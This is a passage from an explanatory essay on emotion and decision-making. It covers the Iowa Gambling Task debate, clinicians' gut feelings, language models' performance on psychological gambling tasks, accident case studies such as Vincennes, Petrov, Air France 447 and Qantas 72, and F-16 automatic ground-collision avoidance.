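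Damasio called his explanation the somatic marker hypothesis ("somatic" means bodily). When a person considers an option that has turned out badly before, the body reacts, perhaps with a tightening stomach or sweaty palms. The brain uses this reaction as a warning and drops the option, so the person has fewer options to think through. An option that has turned out well before produces an encouraging signal in the same way. The brain can also simulate the reaction without waiting for the body, through what Damasio called the "as-if" loop. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets, links options to these signals. It is damaged in patients like EVR.

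Damasio's colleagues at the University of Iowa tested the idea with a card game. The player gets a $2,000 loan in play money and picks 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. The table follows the original schedule in *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

| Deck | Win per card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
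|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | 10 × $100 − $1,250 = −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | 10 × $50 − $250 = +$250 |

Players don't know any of this, and they have to give up the larger wins to do well. In the first experiment, from 1994, 44 healthy people gradually moved to decks C and D, while six patients with frontal damage kept preferring A and B. A second experiment measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Healthy players began to sweat more just before they took a card from a risky deck, but the patients did not.

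In 1997 the team stopped the game every ten cards to ask players what they thought was going on. Healthy players seemed to sweat before risky choices, and to start avoiding them, before they could explain which decks were bad. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but still chose them. Although it comes from only three people, this second result matters more for AI because it suggests that knowing the right answer isn't enough without an emotional signal.

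### What the critics found

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than the Iowa team's open-ended questions had revealed. They gave the game to 40 students. Half answered the original questions, and the other half rated each deck and estimated its wins and losses. Both groups played about equally well. Each time they were asked the detailed questions, most students could already say which decks had served them best so far, and they identified those decks more reliably than they chose them. The sweating might therefore result from what players knew.

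Maia and McClelland also had a different explanation for the patients. Decks A and B look better at first, and deck B pays out for most of its first ten cards before the $1,250 loss. Players therefore have to abandon an early favourite, and people with this kind of brain damage have trouble changing a habit that is no longer rewarded. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah tested this by reordering the cards so that the bad decks didn't look good at the start. The patients then did about as well as healthy players. If they had lacked a general warning signal, they should still have done poorly.

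In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that their hypothesis concerns emotional signals, whether or not the player is conscious of the facts. They also argued that people need a signal to stop an old habit, and that this signal could be emotional. Maia and McClelland (2005) answered that the damaged region connects directly to the brain areas that select actions, so routing signals through the body seems unnecessary. They claimed only that the evidence did not require the hypothesis, not that they had disproved it.

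Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, looked for evidence that bodily signals cause good choices. Six patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease that removes many automatic bodily responses, did better at the game than healthy people, and patients with spinal cord injuries high in the neck did no worse. Supporters of the hypothesis can reply that some signals still reach the brain by other routes, or that the as-if loop fills in for the body. Dunn and colleagues object that this makes the hypothesis almost impossible to disprove. About a fifth of healthy adults also play the game badly, which casts doubt on how much it reveals about everyday decisions.

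Later results have not settled the matter. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) pooled 15 studies of healthy people and found a correlation of 0.22 between sweating before a choice and doing well, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between players. The difference in sweating between good and bad decks was smaller (0.10, from eight studies), and journals had probably published too few negative results. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) found that players' choices improved once they knew something about the decks, with no sign that their bodies had distinguished the decks before then.

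The patients show that a person can know the better option and fail to take it. It is still unclear whether they fail because they lack a feeling or because they can't drop a habit. Either way, they are a poor model of an emotionless machine, because their brains had always relied on the part they lost, whereas designers can connect a machine's conclusions to its actions in some other way.

### Gut feeling as a medical test

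Clinical studies can evaluate a feeling like any other test. The clinician records it before the outcome is known, and the researchers later count the misses and false alarms, which stories about experts usually leave out. For example, Kahneman and Klein describe interviews with nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who noticed life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The interviewers identified the cues the nurses had relied on, some of which were new to the medical literature, and later used them to teach new nurses. But the interviews could not show how many infections the nurses had missed, or how often they had worried about a healthy baby.

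In 2012 Ann Van den Bruel and colleagues published a study in the *BMJ* that could. Belgian doctors, mostly in general practice, recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong with each sick child they saw. The most useful results concern 3,369 children whose illness the doctor had judged not to be serious after examining them. Six of these children later went to hospital with a serious infection. The doctor had felt uneasy about two of the six, and about 44 of the other 3,363:

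sensitivity = 2 / 6 = 33%

specificity = 3,319 / 3,363 = 98.7%

A child the doctor felt uneasy about had roughly a 4% chance of a serious infection, compared with 0.2% for the whole group. So the doctor's unease provided information that the examination had missed, but it also led to 44 false alarms. Doctors did not feel uneasy about four of the six children who had a serious infection, though with so few cases the true sensitivity could be very different. They felt uneasy more often when a child was drowsy, did not laugh or was breathing abnormally, and above all when the parents said that this illness was different from earlier ones.

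In a Spanish study published by Bernardino Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues in 2022, general practitioners recorded whether they felt a sense of alarm about 1,487 patients with a new complaint, and the researchers then checked for cancer and other serious diseases. The doctors had felt alarm about 59% of the patients who had a serious disease (sensitivity) and no alarm about 79% of those who didn't (specificity). About one alarm in eight was correct. These doctors felt alarm much more readily than the Belgian ones, but the patients and diseases also differed, so the figures don't show which group had the better intuition.

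Many hospitals let a nurse call the emergency team simply because she is worried. In 2015 Gooske Douw and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of this worry and found that it can arise with or without a change in pulse, blood pressure or other vital signs. They sorted the reasons for it into ten groups. Most covered signs that anyone could in principle observe, such as a change in breathing or new agitation, but one was a nurse's conviction that something was wrong even though she could not say why.

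These findings support the view that clinicians' feelings contain information, and they fit the idea that much of it comes from recognising patterns. However, none of the studies measured the clinicians' stress or compared their feelings with a machine's judgments from the same cues, and most of the doctors were in ordinary consultations.

### Language models play the same games

If good choices in the Iowa game required bodily feelings, a language model should play it badly. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on the Iowa game and two other psychological tests. It compared them with 360 people with an average age of 19, 120 for each test.

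All five models beat the people at an 80-round version of the Iowa game. In the last ten rounds, people chose the good decks 62% of the time. GPT-4o chose them 71% of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 each did so more than 95% of the time.

The second test, the Cambridge Gambling Task, has no hidden rules. Players see ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bet on the colour of the box that hides a coin. The models almost always picked the more common colour, while people often didn't when the split was close. But the models adjusted their bets to the odds far less than people, who bet little when the split was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini bet about 90% of their points regardless of the odds and got the highest scores. Gemini bet cautiously and scored lower than the people did.

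High bets win this game because each phase lasts only eight rounds and everyone then starts again with 100 points. At six to four, a player who bets 95 of 100 points gains 19 on average:

0.6 × 95 − 0.4 × 95 = 19

The same player has a 40% chance of ending the round with only 5 points. That matters little in the game, because it soon starts over. In a crisis, a loss may be permanent, so the human participants' habit of betting less at poor odds would be safer. A model that gets a top score on this task could therefore be a dangerous adviser to a government that risks a permanent loss.

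In the third test, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, players must work out a sorting rule that changes without warning. Four models beat the people and DeepSeek-R1 matched them. When those four made mistakes, they mostly kept using the old rule, whereas people made more random errors.

### Do the results show that emotion is unnecessary?

These results show that a player can do well at the Iowa game without a body, though this was not really in doubt. Li and colleagues also tested the upper confidence bound method, a simple formula that adds a bonus for seldom-tried decks to each deck's average result so far and picks the deck with the highest total. It scored about as well as the best models, and no one thinks it has feelings. It may even serve the function that Damasio attributed to somatic markers, since it assigns each option a value based on past results.

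The models also had a large advantage in memory. Before every choice, the prompt listed all the earlier rounds with their wins and losses, while people saw the latest result and their running total. Li and colleagues estimated how quickly each player forgot, using a formula that updates a deck's value after every round:

new value = A × old value + effect of the latest result

If the player has just picked a different deck, the last term is zero. A, the share of the old value that the player keeps, averaged 0.71 for people and 0.94 for Claude. After ten rounds, an old loss kept 0.71¹⁰, or about 3%, of its influence on a typical person and 0.94¹⁰, or about 54%, of its influence on Claude. People might have closed much of this gap by taking notes. According to Dunn and colleagues, a similar analysis of patients with frontal lobe damage found that the latest result dominated their choices, so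 poor use of the past may also explain some of their difficulty with the task.

Another objection is that the models had been trained on text about the game. Psychologists have published hundreds of papers on it, and a model that recognises the game can use that material to avoid the decks with the big wins. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by turning the decks into treasure chests, changing the payoffs and rotating the order of the options. GPT-4o also kept its pattern of choices through 19 variants of the prompt. But the new version kept the original's four options, loan of 2,000 and hint to avoid the bad options, so a model could well have recognised it.

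Other research gives reasons to take the objection seriously. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that most of the six models tested became less accurate when researchers reworded questions from a well-known academic test. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), LLM agents had 50 rounds to find out which of two partners was better at a job. They usually settled on one partner within a few rounds, and in many runs they chose the worse one. The upper confidence bound method did not have this problem. Choosing between two partners resembles choosing between decks, so the near-optimal play that Li and colleagues found does not extend to every task of this type.

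Li and colleagues did not test the models for emotion-like states either, and their human players were calm students with no deadline, not experts under stress. Later work, such as *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), has begun to induce emotions in models that play such games.

### Feelings from the decision and stress from the surroundings

Psychologists call a feeling integral if the decision causes it, and incidental if it has another source, such as a quarrel at home. Most of the stress experiments studied incidental stress, since a mock job interview has nothing to do with the puzzle or gamble that follows it. The gambling and gut-feeling studies examined integral feelings. The finding that stress can harm decisions therefore doesn't contradict the finding that feelings can help them.

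Integral feelings don't always help. In 2005 Baba Shiv and colleagues gave people 20 chances to keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid $2.50 for a win. Betting was the better choice because it returned $1.25 on average. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion bet in 84% of the rounds, and healthy people in only 58%. Healthy people bet less after a loss, so they earned less. Their fear misled them even though it came from the decision itself. Bechara and colleagues accept that emotions can disrupt decisions as well as help them.

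Fear of a loss led to worse decisions in Shiv's game because the odds were known and each loss was small. It is more useful when the odds are unknown and one loss could be final, as is often the case in a crisis. The two kinds of feeling can also share a cause. The heat that warned Klein's lieutenant about the basement also helped make the room stressful.

A machine may lose nothing by lacking integral feelings if it receives the cues that produce them. A heat sensor could have raised the same alarm for the lieutenant's crew. But the strongest cue in the Belgian study was a parent's remark that this illness was different, which a monitor that records only pulse and temperature would miss.

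## What accident investigations show about human and machine error

Accident investigators study real decisions that lives depended on. Ships and aircraft carry recorders, so investigators can often compare what the instruments showed, second by second, with what the crew believed. But they cannot recover anyone's heart rate or cortisol level. When they name stress as a cause, they have usually inferred it from the circumstances, and sometimes from the mistake itself, which is circular. To show that stress caused an error, they need evidence of stress other than the error itself, and a reason to think that calm people would have acted differently.

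Four cases come up often in arguments about people and machines. In two of them, the crew of a warship and the crew of an airliner misunderstood what was happening, and hundreds of people died. In the other two, a machine wrongly detected a danger, and people corrected the error.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people on board. Vincennes carried Aegis, then the US Navy's most advanced radar and weapons system. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the system's surviving tapes with the crew's testimony.

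| Time (UTC) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Aircraft at 900 feet, 47 nautical miles away | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", as standing orders required |
| 06:50 | About 6,000 feet, with a civilian code only | Reported a military code and an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet, 29 miles away | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away |
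| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet, 20 miles away | Warned it again by radio, and the captain held his fire |
| 06:53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet, 16 to 14 miles away | Began to report that it was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12,400 feet, 12 miles away | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 13,500 feet, 8 miles away | The first missile hit |

The label "F-14" came from a code that an aircraft's transponder sends in reply to a radio query. Some of these codes are military. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it took off, but his code reader did not follow it automatically. For almost 90 seconds, the reader kept collecting signals from around the airport, where it probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor also checked the airline timetable and found no flight. Cox (2018), the director of the US Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that the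 room was dark, the timetable involved two time zones, and the flight was late.

The altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer began to say, at every gap in the conversation, that it was coming down, and by the end he was shouting. The crew's own radio warnings to the aircraft gave its altitude as 4,000, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, and the petty officer's own screen showed it rising. The officer who advised the captain on air threats had the same figures in front of him but did not check them, because he trusted the men who were reporting. The captain, William Rogers, was busy with the gunboats. One of his guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off the desks.

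The admiral in charge of the inquiry could not reconcile the tapes with the testimony, so he sent for a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist. They arrived after the hearings had closed. The inquiry relied heavily on their advice and concluded that stress, task fixation and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. It also used the term "scenario fulfillment", which Arkin later borrowed when arguing that robots could behave better than soldiers.

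Apart from the error, there were signs of stress, such as the shouting, and few people would have been calm in that room, but it is much less certain that stress changed what the petty officer saw. The U.S. Department of Defense also offers a more ordinary explanation. He may have read out the aircraft's range, which was falling, and his listeners may have taken it for altitude, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. Calm people make these mistakes too. The crew's memories do not settle the matter. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and the inquiry traced one of these memories to 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

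The ship's computer may also have contributed. It gave every aircraft a track number, and the airliner began as 4474. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking the same aircraft as 4131. The ships shared their data, so the computer on Vincennes matched the two tracks, adopted 4131 and dropped 4474. Soon afterwards a British ship used 4474 for a friendly military aircraft more than 100 miles away. According to Cox, Rogers asked about 4474, and his crew told him that it was descending at 450 knots, which described the military aircraft rather than the airliner.

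The inquiry ruled out a "track crossover" because no second aircraft had carried the number 4131. But someone could still have asked for the old number, 4474. The tapes show that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds at about 06:52, when it belonged to an aircraft flying at 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner at 445 or 450 knots, though it was flying at about 380. The match supports Cox's version but does not prove what Rogers heard. If Cox is right, even a calm officer would have received the same false answer by using a number that had been correct a few minutes earlier.

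David Carlson, the captain of Sides, reached a different conclusion about the same aircraft. Cox writes that he judged it to be a civilian airliner because it was climbing steadily and emitted none of an F-14's radar signals. The inquiry records only that he judged it not to be a threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to his ship. The two captains differed in more than their stress, because Sides was not in a gun battle and the aircraft was not flying towards it. Carlson did not pass his correct judgement on to the captain of Vincennes because he had too much confidence in a machine. According to Cox, he assumed that Aegis gave Vincennes a better picture than his own.

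The case still offers this section's best evidence for the emotionless machine. The U.S. Department of Defense concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in his ship's Aegis system. This is uncertain, partly because Aegis could not tell one type of aircraft from another and its large screens could not show altitude. Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe doubted that it settled the question, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack, and this one had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and did not answer.

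An automatic system would also have needed rules for deciding when to fire. After an Iraqi jet hit the frigate Stark with two missiles in 1987, killing 37 sailors, the Navy told its commanders that they did not have to wait until someone shot at them. The new rules lowered the threshold for firing so that crews would not miss another real threat, and a computer that followed those rules would have had the same threshold.

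Focusing on stress can also obscure earlier choices. Cox reports that some officers, including captains of other ships at the scene, thought Rogers had created his own emergency by chasing the gunboats, a pursuit that took Vincennes into Iranian waters. The Navy's TADMUS programme, by contrast, dealt with decisions under pressure.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Stanislav Petrov faced the opposite problem, because his instruments were wrong. On the night of 26 September 1983, the lieutenant colonel was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight a siren went off, and the system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, then four more. It rated the warning as highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, and no missiles arrived. The error was later attributed to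 a rare alignment of sun, clouds and satellite, which produced reflections that the system registered as rocket engine flames.

In later interviews Petrov gave several reasons for his judgement. A country starting a nuclear war would launch hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he knew it had faults. The staff who checked the satellite's images could not see a missile. Ground radars showed nothing either, although missiles so far away would have been below their horizon for the first minutes.

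He also described "a funny feeling in my gut" to David Hoffman of the Washington Post in 1999. In 2013 he told the BBC that he had felt as if he were sitting on a hot frying pan, and that he had never been sure the alarm was false. By his own account he was under severe stress, yet he made the right decision.

These interviews cannot show whether the feeling or the reasoning came first. Petrov may have felt uneasy because five missiles did not fit the pattern of an attack, much as Klein's lieutenant felt uneasy about a fire that was too quiet. Or he may have had the feeling first and found the reasons later. The distinction matters for machines because an engineer could program the argument about five missiles as a rule, such as requiring radar confirmation when a warning shows only a few missiles. No one has shown that the feeling contained anything more than that argument. But nobody had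 written the rule before that night, and Petrov had to think of the objection himself.

The evidence about Petrov is also much thinner than the evidence about Vincennes. Petrov said that he had not filled in the log during the alarm because he had a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and that his superiors reprimanded him for it. The Soviet authorities kept the incident secret, and it became widely known only in the 1990s, after his former commander Yuri Votintsev described it. Most of what people now repeat about Petrov's thoughts comes from his own recollections many years later, when journalists already called him the man who saved the world.

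That title may claim too much. Petrov could not launch missiles himself. He reported to officers who would have looked for confirmation from other sources, as the Russian mission to the United Nations pointed out in 2006 when Petrov received an award in New York. Reporting the alarm as a real attack would still have been dangerous at a time of great tension, but no one can say how the Soviet leaders would have responded.

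Petrov's decision also looks wise partly because the alarm turned out to be false. If the missiles had been real, the same scepticism would have deprived his government of several minutes of warning. American officers rejected similar false alarms in 1979, when someone had loaded a training scenario into a warning computer, and in 1980, when a chip failed. These cases suggest that such officers are good at recognising false alarms, but they don't show whether the officers would believe a true warning, because no real attack has ever tested this.

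### Air France 447, 2009

In an Airbus A330, the pilot's stick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers normally block any input that would make the aircraft stall, but this protection depends on reliable measurements of the air outside. On 1 June 2009, an A330 flying at night from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost those measurements over the Atlantic. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, according to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

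At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected. The captain had left the cockpit for a rest, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots took over the controls. He pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, losing speed. At 2:10:51 a stall warning sounded and continued for 54 seconds. Neither pilot ever mentioned it. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute with its nose still up. It hit the sea at 2:14:28, and all 228 people on board died.

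The speed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds at first. When the BEA simulated the flight without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft rolled slowly to the left, but its height changed little. At least for the first minute, the pilots would have done better to leave the controls almost untouched.

The machine also made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speeds contradicted one another and had switched off the stall protection. They showed the crew the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, but no message identifying the cause. Green guidance bars, which show the pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. When the long stall warning began, the bars indicated that he should raise the nose slightly, which was wrong. Another alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning began.

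The stall warning then became misleading. The computers rejected the readings it needed whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was correct, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. On at least two occasions he seems to have reacted by raising the nose, which stopped the warning and could have made this look like the right response.

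The BEA attributes the pilot's first violent pull on the stick to the startle effect and "emotional shock", made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It is less sure why he kept pulling, but its list of possible reasons includes mental overload, attention to the aircraft's rolling, turbulence, and a wish to climb out of the cloud, which he had expressed before the emergency. The voice recording gives some evidence of stress, since the pilots' sentences became confused and the BEA noted stress in one pilot's tone of voice as he briefed the captain. But nobody measured the stress, and most of the argument for it rests on inferring the pilot's state of mind from his control inputs.

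To test its explanation, the BEA examined 13 other flights on which Airbus A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings at cruising height. None of the crews appears to have carried out the prescribed procedure, and four did not correctly identify the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine cases, and many crews in such events thought it did not fit their situation. Yet all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, their height varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. On another flight, by the Brazilian airline TAM in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, one as far as the stick would go, but the aircraft's height varied by less than 600 feet.

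Those crews were presumably startled too, so startle alone cannot explain why the Air France aircraft crashed and the others did not, although it can explain the first few seconds of the emergency. The comparison also shows that some of the crew's apparent blunders, such as ignoring the procedure and doubting the stall warning, were normal among airline pilots. This flight differed from the others because one pilot kept pulling back on the stick and nobody corrected it. The other pilot told him to descend, but then turned back to the fault messages.

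The causes given for a crash depend partly on who is investigating it. The BEA investigates to prevent accidents and does not apportion blame. Its summary of causes starts with the faulty speed readings, then lists mostly things the crew did or failed to do. On 21 May 2026, however, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" because the companies could have dealt sooner with known risks such as icing of the speed probes and inadequate pilot training. The ruling, which reversed a 2023 acquittal, is not final, since Airbus (2026) announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation,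 France's highest court for such cases. In the appeal court's view, the pilots' confusion was a foreseeable result of decisions that other people had made calmly years earlier.

### Qantas 72, 2008

Eight months before the Air France crash, another A330 had received false data, with the opposite result. On 7 October 2008 Qantas flight 72 was on its way from Singapore to Perth with 315 people on board. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), which published its final report in 2011, traced what followed to one of the three units that supply the flight computers with data about the aircraft's movement through the air. The sequence had four steps:

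1. The unit began to send some of its altitude figures with the label for angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. A very large angle means that the aircraft is about to stall.
2. The flight computers had a filter for such errors. When a reading suddenly jumped, they ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. A second false reading arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, and the filter let it through.
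4. The computers treated the reading as a real danger and pushed the nose down.

The aircraft dropped 650 feet, throwing people and loose objects against the ceiling. Less than three minutes later it pitched down again and lost 400 feet. The two dives injured more than 100 people, 12 of them seriously, but everyone survived. The captain, Kevin Sullivan, pulled back on his stick, and although this had no effect at first, he regained control. False warnings of both a stall and excessive speed sounded in the cockpit, and fault messages kept returning to the screen. Sullivan flew by hand to Learmonth, a remote airfield in Western Australia, and landed about 50 minutes after the first dive.

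The computers reacted to a danger that did not exist because a rare pattern of errors had passed through a filter that its designers thought adequate. Neither fear nor haste caused the failure. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, so the system was generally reliable. Airbus later changed the filter, but the ATSB never found out what had triggered the original fault in the data unit.

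When sensors fail, an automatic system can act on doubtful measurements or hand control to a person who has had no time to prepare. The two A330 flights show the danger of each choice. On Qantas 72, stall protection acted on bad data and pushed the nose down, injuring people on board. Air France 447's computers rejected the data and left the crew to fly without that kind of protection. Everyone on board died, though the protection would probably have saved them if the data had been good.

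Sullivan was clearly under great stress. His 2019 memoir, *No Man's Land*, describes the emergency and the post-traumatic stress that followed. Nobody cites stress as a cause of his safe landing, but if he had crashed, investigators could easily have cited startle, conflicting alarms and mental overload. He also had advantages that the Air France crew lacked. It was the middle of the day, he was already in his seat, and the aircraft's behaviour left no doubt that something was wrong. His experience flying fighters for the US Navy may also have helped, but a single flight cannot show how much.

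### What accident reports leave out

People judge a decision more harshly when they know that it ended badly. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues published an experiment in which 112 anaesthetists rated the care that patients had received in real cases. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points. Accident investigators also know the outcome before they start, and they know which readings mattered. The crew of the Vincennes had to work out the aircraft's altitude amid gunfire, radio calls and a jammed gun.

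Selection creates a separate problem. Suppose 1,000 crews meet the same technical failure, using invented figures. Of the 900 crews that are severely stressed, 9 crash, and of the 100 that stay calm, 1 crashes.

share of crashes with a stressed crew = 9 / 10 = 90%

crash rate of stressed crews = 9 / 900 = 1%

crash rate of calm crews = 1 / 100 = 1%

An investigator who studied only the ten crashes would find stress in nine of them and might well blame it, even though stress made no difference. To see that, the investigator would also need to study the 990 crews who landed safely, but usually nobody writes a long report on them. The 13 flights that the BEA compared with Air France 447 partly fill this gap, but they were flights for which recordings and crew accounts happened to exist. The BEA left out the TAM flight because it had no report from the crew.

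Accident reports leave out many successes by both people and machines. When a pilot notices a false reading and ignores it, the event may leave only a line in a maintenance log, so accident files understate how often people correct machines. Investigators wrote a detailed report on the 2002 collision over Überlingen, in which a controller and a collision-avoidance system gave one crew opposite orders, but they do not write one each time such a system keeps two aircraft apart. Counting famous cases on each side therefore cannot establish whether people or machines make fewer mistakes.

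Even a complete accident record would not show what a different decision-maker would have done. Engineers could feed the radar data from the Vincennes tapes to a modern system and see whether it recommended firing, but they would already know that the aircraft was an airliner and could easily choose a threshold that gave the right answer. A fair test would also have to include the data from Stark and from many other approaches by harmless and hostile aircraft, without telling the engineers which was which.

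## Automatic systems that take over in emergencies

Air forces, airlines and ambulance services already use machines that act or advise in emergencies, and some have years of results. The strongest evidence for using them comes from systems that act when a person is unconscious, disoriented or too slow.

### Ground-collision avoidance in fighter jets

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. They may black out when a tight turn drains too much blood from the brain, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target for too long. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes account for 75% of pilot deaths in the F-16.

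Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with NASA and the US Air Force, which has used it on F-16s since 2014. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes how it works:

1. The computer predicts the aircraft's path from its position and height.
2. It compares this path with a stored map of the height of the ground.
3. If the two meet, it prompts the pilot to pull up, but leaves the controls alone while there is still room to escape.
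4. When that room has almost run out, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity.
5. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the pilot gets the controls back.

The wait matters because fighter pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose. A simplified example shows how long the system can wait. Suppose an F-16 is already upright and diving at 45 degrees at 200 metres per second. Gravity uses up about 1g of the 5g pull, which leaves 4g, or 39.2 m/s², to bend the path into part of a circle:

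radius = 200² / 39.2 ≈ 1,020 m

height lost = 1,020 × (1 − cos 45°) ≈ 300 m

The aircraft loses 141 metres of height every second until the pull-up starts. A pilot who takes two seconds to react would need the warning about 280 metres above the point where the autopilot has to act, and many dives at that height are deliberate. Because the autopilot responds faster, it can have both fewer misses and fewer false alarms.

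The Air Force requires the system to do no harm, not interfere with the pilot, and prevent collisions, in that order of priority. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) strictly defines not interfering as acting only when the escape maneuver requires at least one control to reach its limit. If a gentler maneuver would have been enough, the system acted too early.

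An F-16 student blacked out in a turn of more than 8g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted "recover" over the radio. Auto GCAS pulled it up with less than four seconds to spare. Two more pilots blacked out over Nevada in 2020, and Popular Science reports that the system engaged at about 2,600 feet in one case and 4,000 feet in the other. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center, quoted by Futurism, said that their actions alone would have come too late. Accident investigators can rarely be so confident about what would have happened otherwise, but here they only had to extend the path of a diving aircraft by a few seconds.

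The automatic ground collision avoidance system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, by the latest count. Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary, gave these figures when announcing that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). They may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's website lists the same figures beside plans for 2019 that it still describes as future. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

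Both counts come from organisations that developed the system, and neither includes the times it failed to prevent a crash. The laboratory says Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes, but that is a claim about its capability, not a rate observed in service. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) offers better support. It reports that the system significantly reduced these crashes among fighters, where systems that only warn the pilot had not reduced them enough. Auto GCAS also made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure in test flights that ended in 2010.

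The Air Force could have had the system much earlier. It worked by the early 1990s, but the programme stopped, partly because of a flawed analysis of crashes. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had counted accidents without dividing them by hours flown. His corrected analysis showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all.

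Test pilots wanted to be able to override the system at any time. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems* reports that the test team changed its view after flights over varied terrain showed the effect of even the slightest override. The F-16 version does have an override. The US Navy also plans to fit the system to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

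Automatic ground collision avoidance is harder to apply to other aircraft. A transport aircraft cannot climb away at 5g, so it may have to turn to avoid a mountain instead. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) tested a NASA version tuned for light aircraft, which prevented a collision in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. But when the researchers ran it on recorded data from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have taken control unnecessarily in over 30% of them. Many of these activations were near airports, where pilots fly low because they are landing. LeClair and colleagues report few unnecessary activations with a related system, but they had only 61 hours of test flights.

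### An aircraft that landed with two healthy pilots on board

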